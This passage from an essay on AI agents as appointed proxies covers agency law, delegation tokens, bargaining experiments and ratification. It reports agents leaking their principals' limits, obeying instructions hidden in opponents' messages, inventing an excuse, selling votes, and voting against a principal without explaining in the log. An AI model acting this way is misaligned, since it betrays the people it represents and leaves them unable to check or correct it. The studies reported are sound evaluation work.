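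To appoint a proxy, Rosa has to tell it what she wants, set limits on what it may do, and decide when it must ask her first. Afterwards she needs a record of what it did, time to review it, and a way to end the arrangement. Lawyers worked out rules for most of this long before there were computers, and engineers are now trying to write software that enforces some of those rules.

### The law of agency

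In law, an *agent* is someone who acts for another person, the principal, with that person's agreement and under their control. In computing, the word usually means a program that carries out a task with some independence. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) point out in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that both uses share the core idea of acting on somebody else's behalf.

American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It says that an agent has *actual authority* to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants her to do, based on what the principal has said or done. If Rosa asks a lawyer to deal with the triage rule and complains about the rule in the same conversation, the lawyer can reasonably believe that she may write to management and ask for changes, but not that she may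 accept the rule.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes five duties from the *Restatement*. An agent must act for the principal's benefit (loyalty), stay within actual authority (obedience), keep the principal's secrets (confidentiality), be truthful (candour) and make a proper effort (diligence).

Rosa can dismiss the lawyer at almost any time, even if she promised to keep her for a year, although she may then owe compensation. The lawyer's actual authority ends when she learns of the dismissal. But if management has dealt with the lawyer before and hasn't heard about the dismissal, it may still be able to hold Rosa to an agreement the lawyer signs the next day, because it reasonably believes the lawyer speaks for her. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. To end the arrangement safely, Rosa has to tell management as well as the lawyer.

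The law of agency doesn't apply directly to a language model, because the *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, not as an agent. A court would therefore probably treat a vote from Rosa's own proxy as something Rosa did, much like an email from her account, and she couldn't sue the proxy for disloyalty. She would have to pursue the company that supplied it, under terms she probably accepted without reading. The law of agency is still a useful description of what a good proxy would do.

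| Part of the appointment | Law of agency | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the principal conveys determines the agent's actual authority | An interview that becomes a prompt |
| Scope | The agent must stay within that authority | Limits in a signed digital token |
| Asking first | The agent needs approval for anything beyond it | An approval step before certain actions |
| Record | The agent must keep accounts for the principal | A log of messages, offers and votes |
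| Review | The agent must tell the principal what she would want to know | A summary, or a plan to approve |
| Revocation | The principal can end the authority | Expiry dates and cancelled tokens |

### Proving who sent the proxy

When a program submits a vote in Rosa's name, the committee needs to know whether she appointed it, what she allowed it to do, and whether she has since dismissed it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes a *delegation token*, a signed digital file that an agent presents when it acts. Rosa could write limits into the file, such as a list of the ballots on which the agent may vote. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, a standard that many websites use to let people log in with an account from another site. OpenID Connect already supports cancelling a token. The paper also considers signed credentials that reveal only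 what the other side needs, so Rosa's agent could prove that she is on the staff without giving her age or her ward.

Existing standards don't fit agents very well. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the buttons that let an app see your calendar, assumes a person who consents on the spot and a single handover of permission. An agent may act days after the person consented and may pass work to other agents. Developers who use the old system unchanged tend either to let the agent present the user's own token or to give it a key that grants far more access than it needs. If Rosa's agent presents her own token, the committee's records will show Rosa voting in person, the same false impression that the hospital's scheme created.

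*AI Identity* also sets out the principle that each handover should narrow what an agent may do. If Rosa's proxy asks another program to summarize the draft rule, that program might get permission to read the rule but not to vote on it. Nobody has yet finished a standard for recording such a chain of permissions so that others can check it.

Cancelling permission is more complicated when people share an agent. If Rosa and Tom both authorize an agent that the union runs and Rosa later withdraws, the agent should lose its permission to speak for her but go on working for Tom. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that tracks each authorization separately, so that a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorization remains valid. The survey also describes a method that records what an agent has done and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.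 For example, Rosa might let her proxy read her private notes and write to management, but forbid it to write to management after reading the notes.

These methods can show that Rosa allowed her proxy to vote on the triage rule, but not that it voted as she wanted. A program can easily check whether a ballot is on a list, but it has no similar way to check whether an agent obeyed the instruction "vote the way I would".

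### When a proxy should ask first

Rosa may let her proxy vote on workplace rules but want to hear about some votes beforehand. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that for each kind of action, users of its Claude models can choose to always allow it, require approval, or block it. Rosa could let her proxy read draft rules freely, require her approval before it accepts one, and block it from sending anyone her survey answers.

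Anthropic reports that people sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, so requiring approval for everything can fail to keep them in control. One of its products therefore shows users the agent's whole plan at the start, so they can edit it and approve it once. Anthropic also trains its models to pause when they meet a question of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This shows that the model responds to difficulty, but not that it asks the right questions.

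Asking the person also takes more time than it might seem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. A nurse would use agents far less than Anthropic's staff do, but would also have less time at a desk to answer them.

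A simple rule for weighing these costs uses three quantities. Let p be the chance that the proxy's guess is wrong, L the cost to Rosa of a wrong guess, and c the cost of interrupting her. If her answer would settle the matter, the proxy should ask when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

Suppose a question takes Rosa a minute to answer, and a wrong vote would mean an hour of extra phone calls for her. The proxy should then ask unless it is more than 98 percent sure. It should never ask about the colour of an icon if a wrong vote would have no effect she would notice. The rule is hard to apply because the proxy has to estimate both p, the chance that its vote would be wrong, and L, the harm a wrong vote would do. A model that can't tell when a person's stated preferences leave a question open will underestimate p.

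The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suggest a way to improve these estimates in the book excerpt in AI Frontiers. Their proxy would vote without asking when its user's past behaviour clearly indicates a position, and ask her otherwise. It would also guess her answers to some questions and then check them with her. Each correction would help the proxy learn how often it needs to ask, and help her learn how far to trust it. Users could choose how often to hear from their proxy, since people differ in how many mistakes they will tolerate.

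### Sixty-nine people and a snowboard

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare test of appointed proxies that bargained for real people over real goods. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office who wanted to buy and sell belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each participant had $100 to spend, paid afterwards as a gift card and adjusted for their purchases and sales.

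The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel for a week. They did so without asking their principals to approve any deal, and Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend that arrangement outside an experiment. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

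Anthropic ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants learned which version was real and how the versions differed only after answering a survey about all four.

The table shows the estimated advantage of having the stronger model. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good, so a smaller value is better evidence of a real difference.

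| Outcome | Effect of the stronger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. These are large differences in a market where half the items sold for $12 or less. The price estimates are less certain than they look, because the agents chose which deals to make. If the Opus agents found better opportunities, the prices of completed deals may overstate their skill at bargaining.

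The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could hide some unfairness, because deals that were too good for the seller would offset deals that were too good for the buyer. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those they got with Haiku. If people were choosing at random, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

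That is weak evidence that people can't tell a good agent from a bad one. With only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell. The losses were also small. The average person in the real market took part in about five deals, so a price $2.50 worse each time would have cost them about $14, plus whatever they missed by making fewer deals. People who don't notice a loss that small could still notice a bad contract.

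### What the instructions did

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, since they would be dealing with colleagues, and one told his agent to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling, on what buyers paid, or on selling prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices these participants had asked for. Anthropic notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra did find that the way people prompted their agents affected the results. The Project Deal finding concerns only bargaining style. Instructions about what to buy and sell clearly mattered, since the agents needed them to list their principals' belongings.

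The agents could also follow instructions too closely. An employee called Rowan asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. When it advertised for a bike, it said it had up to $100 to spend. This was no secret, since everyone in the market had $100, but few people start a negotiation by stating their whole budget. Another agent excused a late reply by claiming it had been moving into a new home. This invention was harmless in a conversation about borrowing a dog for the day, but a human agent who invented facts in a negotiation would breach the duty of candour.

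Someone's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had modelled his taste so accurately from so little information. The purchase also shows what a short interview can leave out. The man presumably hadn't thought to say that he didn't want a second identical snowboard, because no human shopping for him would have needed to be told.

Project Deal is better evidence about trading goods than about agreeing on principles. A price limit is easy to state and easy for an agent to obey, but Rosa has no number for how much information about her patients she would give up. Forty-six percent of the participants said they would pay for such a service, but they were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents, and the figure may not hold for people who don't work at an AI company. An agent's mistaken vote would also help impose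 a rule on 199 other people, whereas buying a duplicate snowboard harms nobody but the buyer.

### Five minutes about books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, appeared in September. Employees across six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could compare each agent's ranking with its principal's.

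The agents agreed with their principals on 61 percent of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agents put about 27 in the right order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which is fair, and people may not have firm preferences between books they haven't read. But under the rule above, an agent with a 39 percent chance of getting a choice wrong should ask its principal whenever a mistake would be more than about two and a half times as bad as the bother of being asked.

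According to Anthropic, the market fell short of its potential mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and much less because of how they traded. Its researchers also reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Better bargaining therefore can't make up for a poor interview, which affects what kind of procedure proxies should enter. Hoshino and colleagues compared simulated markets in which language-model agents negotiated freely with markets in which they submitted rankings to a central procedure that matched them. The central procedures generally gave more efficient and more stable results, meaning that fewer pairs of participants would both have preferred each other to the matches they had. The agents also reported their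 preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments. If proxies only have to report a ranking, their negotiating skill may matter less. But a proxy that misunderstands a person's preferences will still submit the wrong ranking, so the interview matters as much as before.

### Testing the duties

Anthropic tested its own agents with its own staff, so Liu's independent benchmark is valuable even though it used simulated principals. In it, an agent negotiates for someone over things like a refund, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. The agent faces each of 252 situations under seven tactics that the other side might use.

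The principal sets two limits. The agent may accept anything at or above the higher limit on its own, must ask about anything between the two, and must never accept anything below the lower one. In 30 percent of the scenarios, the principal raises the lower limit partway through, which tests whether the agent obeys a partial withdrawal of its authority. In 10 percent, no acceptable agreement exists, and the agent should walk away.

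The other side follows a fixed script and takes advantage of anything the agent gives away. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and refuses to move. Liu measures how well the principal did as

surplus = (v − r) / (v* − r)

where v is the value of the agreement, r is the principal's limit, and v* is the best value that a faithful agent could have reached. Suppose Rosa is selling a bike, would take no less than $40, and could get $60. If her agent gets $54, the surplus is 14/20, or 0.7. A careful program with hand-written rules averaged a surplus of 0.70 on the benchmark. When Liu added one sentence that stated the principal's limit, and changed nothing else, the surplus fell to zero.

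An episode counts as a *faithful success* if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaching the duties of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The careful program managed this in 92 percent of test scenarios, while 17 language models ranged from 6 to 75 percent. Individual models revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of episodes. When the other side hid an instruction in a message, the models obeyed it in 5 to 57 percent of cases. Across all the models, 48 percent of the agreements involved a breach of at least one duty.

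Models that closed more deals also tended to score better on faithful success, so the number of deals is a somewhat useful measure of a model. But if a principal knows only that her proxy reached a particular agreement, there is about an even chance, on these figures, that the proxy broke a duty on the way.

The figures probably overstate the danger with the best current systems. All 17 models were open ones that Liu could run locally, with any extended reasoning switched off or set low. The scripted opponent was also deliberately harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit the other side's limit even when they know it. More worryingly, neither prompting nor a safeguard in the surrounding code substantially raised faithful success on the one model Liu tried them on. A principal might not be able to fix a weak proxy by instructing it more firmly.

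In Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with agents on both sides, leading models did well under ideal conditions, but their results got worse as the market grew. Problems also appeared, including manipulation and a bias towards the first offer to arrive, which would lead a proxy to favour whoever runs the fastest program.

### Agents that vote

Shareholders already appoint proxies to vote at company meetings, so AI agents that vote could follow an established practice. Schneier and Sanders say that people have also proposed AI proxies for the investment funds that control many of these votes. For citizens, they imagine AI proxies voting on ballots with far more questions than anyone has time to study. Proxies could also negotiate the wording of proposals, which voters usually can't do. Today, a popular proposal can fail because a phrase was slightly off, and its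 supporters may wait years to try again.

Stanford professor Andrew Hall founded Free Systems, a research lab that builds such agents and tries to break them, and he describes his work in Stanford GSB's *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*. *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports on a class in which thirty students trained AI legislators to represent them. In one simulated session, an agent sold its vote on every proposal for tokens. Another voted against its student's preferences on every issue and refused to explain itself in the log.

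These were all appointed proxies. The one that voted against its student disobeyed, and the empty log left the student without the record she would need to correct her proxy. A classroom exercise can't show how common such failures are. The students caught them, but they were watching the session on a screen, and people appoint proxies partly so that they don't have to watch.

An agent can also fail because of text that somebody else wrote. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, another report from the lab, describes a personal agent that advised its user on how to vote as a shareholder. The agent changed its advice when the user gave it a different version of the proposal. If the versions differ only in wording, whoever drafts a proposal has some control over other people's proxies.

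One way to limit the damage is to let the software advise and leave the vote to the person. *Democracy on Mars 3* distinguishes a tool that predicts how someone would answer from a personal voting consultant, and considers the consultant more ambitious, with greater possible gains and larger risks. The consultant could help Rosa work out what she thinks about a question she has never considered. It could also steer her while she believed the vote was entirely her own.

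Schneier and Sanders have a related worry about their own proposal. They write that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so the preferences aren't already there for an AI to discover. If proxies do the debating, people may form fewer views for them to represent. People might also start to believe the AI's version of what they want. Being able to dismiss the proxy wouldn't help then, since someone who has adopted its views would see no reason to dismiss it.

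### Dismissal depends on noticing

If a proxy that Rosa appointed accepts a rule within the limits she set, management can fairly say that she agreed to it, just as it could if her lawyer had signed. The proxy has her authority, and she can change its instructions or replace it without anyone's help. She therefore has the power to sanction it that accountability theorists ask for, at least by removing it.

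Rosa can use that power only if she finds out that her proxy is doing badly. In Project Deal, participants compared the results of four markets side by side and still had trouble telling which agent had served them better. Ordinary principals see one result and have nothing to compare it to. If Rosa's proxy accepts a rule with one small exception for night nurses, she won't know that a better proxy would have got two.

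Spot checks would help with mistakes about her views. Suppose that every so often the proxy asks Rosa for her own answer before showing its guess. If it is wrong about 20 percent of the time and she checks ten of its decisions at random, the chance that she finds at least one mistake is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If the proxy is wrong only 5 percent of the time, the chance of catching an error in ten checks falls to about 40 percent. Ten checks are enough to expose a bad proxy, but not to tell a good one from an excellent one. Rosa also can't use them to judge how well the proxy bargains, because that depends on what the other side would have accepted. She would have to rely on independent tests like Liu's for that, much as people rely on crash tests when they buy a car.

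The other problem that appointment doesn't solve is that ten minutes of instructions can't cover everything that might come up. A human agent fills the gaps with common sense and her knowledge of the principal, and asks about the rest. A model fills them partly with whatever its training makes likely. Because Rosa appointed the proxy, everyone will treat its guesses as hers, so the gaps may do more harm than they would with a proxy she had never heard of.

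Appointment also does not make the proxies equal. If management uses the strongest model on the market to negotiate and nurses use a free one, the nurses will probably get worse terms and may not realize it. A union could buy one good model for all its members. They would then depend on the union's choice, but the union would still be a better supplier than the hospital.

### Rosa appoints her own

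Suppose the union offers its members a proxy, and Rosa sets one up. In a ten-minute interview, she says she gets too many alerts but wants to keep the risk estimates because they help her get a doctor to come. The proxy may vote against any rule that takes information away from nurses. It must ask her before accepting such a rule or telling management anything about how she does her job. The appointment runs until the end of the year unless she ends it sooner.

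The draft triage rule arrives on a weekday morning while Rosa is asleep. It would hide the estimates from nurses, so the proxy has her authority to vote no. The proxy votes no, tells the committee that a proxy cast the vote, and records the instruction it relied on. If Rosa disagrees when she wakes up, she can change the vote before the count.

That afternoon management offers to let nurses see the estimates above 30 percent and to put a second doctor on duty at night. Rosa has said nothing about either part, and she told the proxy to ask before accepting any limits on information. So it should wait until she is awake and ask her a few questions that only she can answer.

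- How often do you phone a doctor about a patient whose estimate is below 30 percent?
- If a second doctor were on duty, would you still need the estimates?
- What would you want in writing about the second doctor before you gave anything up?
- May I tell the committee that doctors come when you quote a number, but not when you say you're worried?

The proxy shouldn't ask whether she minds that the new draft says "clinician" instead of "doctor", unless the change affects who can see the estimates. It should note the change in the record, where she can find it if she cares.

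If she doesn't reply before the count, the proxy should leave her "no" on the original rule in place and abstain on the compromise. Since the rule needs 134 yes votes, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, and the proxy should tell her that too. If she replies that she wants to hear what the others on nights think before she decides, more questions from the proxy won't help. It should tell the committee that Rosa hasn't made up her mind and ask it to delay the count until after the evening handover.

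## Asking people afterwards whether the proxy spoke for them

Rosa's colleague Tom never set up a proxy with the union, so the hospital used the one it had built from his staff record. That proxy voted for the triage rule, which passed by 136 to 64, and nurses lost the risk estimates. A week later a manager emails Tom the proxy's vote and explanation and asks whether it spoke for him. Tom replies, "Yes, that was my view."

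Management could treat Tom's reply as evidence that the proxy represented him when it voted. The reply would then be a *retrospective endorsement*, a person's judgment, after seeing what a proxy said or did, that it spoke for them. Management could also treat the reply as Tom now adopting the vote and binding himself to it, which lawyers call *ratification*. Tom might ratify a vote that was never his view, because he has decided he can live with the rule. He might also recognise the vote as exactly his view and still refuse to ratify it, because nobody asked him to cast it.

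### Adopting a vote after the fact

The American Law Institute's *Restatement* defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Once ratified, the act counts as if the agent had acted with actual authority. Agents often overstep their authority by mistake, and their principals sometimes want to keep the result anyway.

DeMott, the principal drafter of the current *Restatement*, explains in *Ratification* that people can appoint an agent in quite general terms, but to ratify an act they must know all the material facts, and their consent must refer to that particular act. In one of her examples, a lawyer settled his client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects clients of dishonest lawyers. The insurer on the other side argued that the client had ratified the settlement by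 accepting this money, but a Colorado court held that this didn't clearly follow, since he had signed nothing to that effect.

Tom's reply probably falls short too. He would need to know what the rule took away from him, that his vote counted towards the 134, which records the proxy used, and that he was free to say no. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for American juries, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events. A court might not apply this standard to a staff vote, but it carefully describes what adopting somebody else's act involves.

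People can also ratify without saying anything. Harris writes in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court* that a person who knows the facts can ratify an act by trying to take advantage of it or by waiting too long to object. Management might therefore point out that Tom used the new screen for a month without complaint. But under the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), a principal does not ratify an unauthorized purchase merely by benefiting from it if he learned the facts only when it was too late to undo the purchase. Tom's use of the screen is even weaker evidence of ratification, because it was the only one on the ward.

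Whether silence counts as ratification can decide a vote. DeMott reports that under German law the other party may demand an answer, and no reply within two weeks counts as a refusal. An early version of a set of European contract principles treated silence as ratification, and a later version reversed this. Suppose the hospital writes to the 136 people whose proxies voted yes. Ninety ratify, two refuse and 44 don't reply. Under the German approach there are 90 yes votes and the triage rule fails. If silence counts as ratification, there are 134, exactly enough to pass it.

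A principal usually can't ratify only the parts of an agreement she likes, because the other side would have to honour terms it never accepted. If a proxy had agreed to give up most of the estimates in exchange for a second doctor at night, Tom couldn't keep the doctor and reject the rest. He must also be free to refuse. In American law, someone who ratifies only to avoid a loss does not release the agent from blame. If the hospital has already retrained everyone, and Tom tells his manager to leave the rule alone because switching back in midwinter would be worse, he has accepted the rule but can still blame the proxy for agreeing to it.

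The law also protects the other party, who may have passed up better offers while the principal made up her mind. DeMott has less sympathy for a party that knew from the start that the agent had no authority, since that party was gambling. The hospital knew the proxy had no authority, because it both set up the proxy and received its vote.

### Whether a later yes makes it right to have acted

Even a proper ratification doesn't show that the hospital was entitled to act without asking. Ratification normally releases an agent from his principal's claims against him, and an agent who had done nothing wrong would face no such claims.

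Some philosophers have defended the bolder idea that a person's later agreement can justify paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin (not the Dworkin of the poker game) described parental paternalism as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977. Her condition, quoted in Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), is that the person must explicitly consent before the interference, consent afterwards, or at least be disposed to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant piece of information.

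Van De Veer objected that a person who can give up a right keeps it until she does. If Tom had a right on Tuesday that nobody vote in his name, nothing he says a week later can change that. In a later book, Van De Veer added that lightning might strike the person before she consents, and the morality of the interference would then depend on chance.

Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, argues that a justification has to be available when someone needs it. A father deciding whether to withhold ice cream from a four-year-old until he eats his vegetables can't rely on what the boy will think when he grows up. The boy may also change his mind several times. Husak adds that being glad of something isn't the same as consenting to it. If his wife left him and he later married a woman he loved more, he might come to be glad that his first wife left, but she couldn't claim in the divorce that he had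 consented.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, accepts that being glad about an act afterwards is not the same as consenting to it. If a prankster throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, you can be glad and still demand the price of the bag. Chwang thinks consent depends on *not minding*, which means giving up any claim to complain or be compensated, and people can do that after an act as well as before it. He answers the lightning objection by distinguishing two ways to judge an act, by how it turns out or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. If we judge by how it turns out, bad luck can upset prior consent too, for instance when someone misleads a surgeon into thinking that a patient agreed. If we judge by reasonable expectation, lightning makes no difference to either prior or subsequent consent.

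Even if Chwang is right, management gains little. If the test is reasonable expectations, management needed good grounds before the vote, and Tom's later approval can't add to them. If the test is results, the hospital wronged everyone who turns out to mind, and it took that risk with 200 people it could have asked. Chwang's best example is John Stuart Mill's officer, who pulls a man back from an unsafe bridge because there is no time to warn him, but the hospital had time to ask.

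A later objection has a clearer effect. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that if the man on the bridge condemns his rescue, it would be wrong to interfere again, though the first interference wasn't wrong if nobody knew he would object. Likewise, if Tom objects to his proxy, the hospital has no excuse for using it again.

### How easily people say yes

Tom's reply might still be good evidence about the proxy, depending on how often people say yes to a view that isn't theirs. Psychologists have tested this with a magic trick.

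Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. One was that governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of email as a way to fight crime and terrorism. The statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when people turned the page over. This uncovered a reversed version, in which governments ought to permit the surveillance, but left the ratings unchanged. The researchers then asked each person to read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three were now the opposite of what the person had meant.

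People noticed just under half of the reversed answers, including those they reported suspecting only in the interview afterwards. Sixty-nine percent of people accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters, who worked from transcripts without knowing which answers had changed, judged that 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

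*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first demonstration, by Johansson, Hall and colleagues. People picked the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. They didn't remark on 87 percent of these swaps at the time. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish general election to place them in the opposite political camp. The voters detected no more than 22 percent of the changes.

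The effect has limits. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected only 12 percent of the alterations in one experiment but 41 percent in another. The experiments differed in several ways, but one possible reason is that the first used a paper survey, and people don't expect paper to change by itself but know that computers malfunction. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), conducted in Argentina, did not find the changes in voting intentions that researchers had seen in Sweden. The Argentine participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

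Tom's situation differs somewhat because he knows that a program wrote the answer. He may be more critical of an email headed "our software's guess at your view" than of one headed "your response". On the other hand, people in the experiments had stated their own view a few minutes earlier and could have noticed the conflict, while Tom had never answered the question. Hall and colleagues reject the conclusion that people's opinions aren't real. They suggest that many people can see merit in more than one side and are good at finding reasons. Tom may therefore be sincere when he says yes, and the hospital might still learn little about whether he would have said yes to the opposite.

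### A blind test

A better test would have Tom answer before he sees anything, and would compare his reaction to his own proxy with his reaction to someone else's.

1. Tom reads the draft rule, votes, writes a few lines about why, and says how sure he is. The researchers put his answer away.
2. They prepare three short texts. One is his proxy's vote and explanation, one comes from the proxy of a colleague chosen at random, and one is a plain summary of what Tom wrote himself.
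3. An editor rewrites all three in the same style and at the same length, and takes out personal details.
4. A week later Tom reads them in random order, without labels. For each he says whether the vote is his, whether the reason is his, and how confident he is.
5. The researchers compare his judgments with the answer he gave at the start, and then tell him which text was which.

The stranger's proxy shows how often people endorse a text that has nothing to do with them. The plain summary shows how often they endorse a text that is certainly theirs. Even that rate will be below 100 percent, because people change their minds and dislike other people's wording. Suppose staff endorse strangers' proxies 70 percent of the time, their own proxies 80 percent and the summaries 90 percent. Their own proxies have then closed half the gap between the other two, and the 80 percent figure alone would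 make them look much better than that.

The editing matters because people can recognise a voice without agreeing with what it says. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of people who knew one another played a game in which one person tried to tell a friend from an impersonator by text. Players relied on writing style, personality and facts about the friend's life. Tom might likewise endorse a text because it makes his kind of joke.

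The staff also have to disagree on the question. Even if 120 of them support the rule and 80 oppose it, two colleagues picked at random will vote the same way about 52 percent of the time, so Tom will often have good reason to endorse a stranger's vote. Two colleagues' reasons are more likely to differ than their votes.

The answer from the first step helps to interpret the later judgment.

| Proxy's answer and Tom's first answer | Tom's later judgment | Likely explanation |
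|---|---|---|
| Same | Endorses | The proxy had his view |
| Same | Refuses | He has changed his mind or dislikes the wording |
| Different | Endorses | He accepts too easily, or the text persuaded him |
| Different | Refuses | The proxy was wrong |

### What one endorsement is worth

Suppose that 80 percent of staff endorse their own proxy and 70 percent endorse a stranger's. The supplier has mixed up some files, so there is an even chance that the proxy Tom saw came from his own record. He endorses it. The chance that it was his is now

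(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

so his yes has raised the chance from 50 percent to about 53. If he refuses, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40

His refusal moves the estimate by ten points, three times as far as his endorsement. When most people endorse whatever they see, the hospital should expect an endorsement anyway, while a refusal is rarer and harder to explain. If people instead endorsed their own proxy half the time and a stranger's only a tenth of the time, an endorsement would be the stronger evidence, raising the estimate to 83 percent. The choice-blindness experiments make it seem unlikely that people would be that selective.

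Refusing also takes more effort than agreeing, because Tom has to notice that something is off, disagree with a fluent explanation, and perhaps disappoint his manager. Refusals can still be wrong, and in this example a fifth of the staff reject a proxy that did speak for them, possibly because they resent having one. But the hospital has no reason to argue with a refusal, because it can ask Tom what he thinks.

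Each extra question helps only a little. If Tom judged ten separate answers from the same proxy and endorsed eight, the typical result for his own proxy, the chance that it was his would rise to just 56 percent. The test works better for judging the whole set of proxies, but the hospital would still need roughly 290 people, each judging one answer of each kind, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 80 and 70 percent by the usual statistical standard. It has 200, so each would have to judge several.

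### What people have said about model-written statements

The most encouraging figure comes from *Generative Social Choice* (2025) by Fish and colleagues, which Lazar and Manuali describe. GPT-4 wrote new statements based on participants' opinions on an issue, and acted as each participant's proxy by predicting how they would rate any statement. The aim was a short list of statements that represented the group proportionally. If 100 people get a list of five, any 20 who would all rate the same statement highly are a large enough group to be represented. When researchers showed people the result, 84 percent said that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

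That is a high figure for a subject many people feel strongly about, and it is good evidence that a model can write statements people are happy with. To judge how well the statements represent individuals, we would also need to know what share of people would have said the same about a statement assigned to someone else. One statement also serves many people, so endorsing it is more like signing a petition than recognising one's own words.

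*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) comes closer to testing digital twins on the people they model. Eighty-eight crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, answered questions themselves, then saw their twins' predictions and rated the system's accuracy and trustworthiness. Answering first kept the twins from influencing their answers. But the workers saw only questions on which the model had been more than 75 percent confident, so the results may not hold where it has less information, as Tom's proxy did. Having workers also rate a stranger's twin would show how much of their approval depended on the twin being modeled on them.

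Wellyanto and colleagues did compare a model with a human imitator. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages and had 20 of his friends and colleagues chat with anonymous partners. The friends picked the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and picked the system over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, and the study covers only one man. It also tests whether a model can pass for him, not whether he would endorse what it said. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which imitations fooled strangers far more easily than acquaintances, and a hospital committee that has never met Tom is in the strangers' position.

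Other studies omit the person's own judgment or make it hard to interpret. Jarrett and colleagues used a model to predict participants' payoffs, and people in Project Deal ranked whole markets but did not reliably prefer the stronger agent. No one seems to have published a test that combines a prior answer, a stranger's proxy and a blind judgment by the person represented.

### Where the test gives no answer

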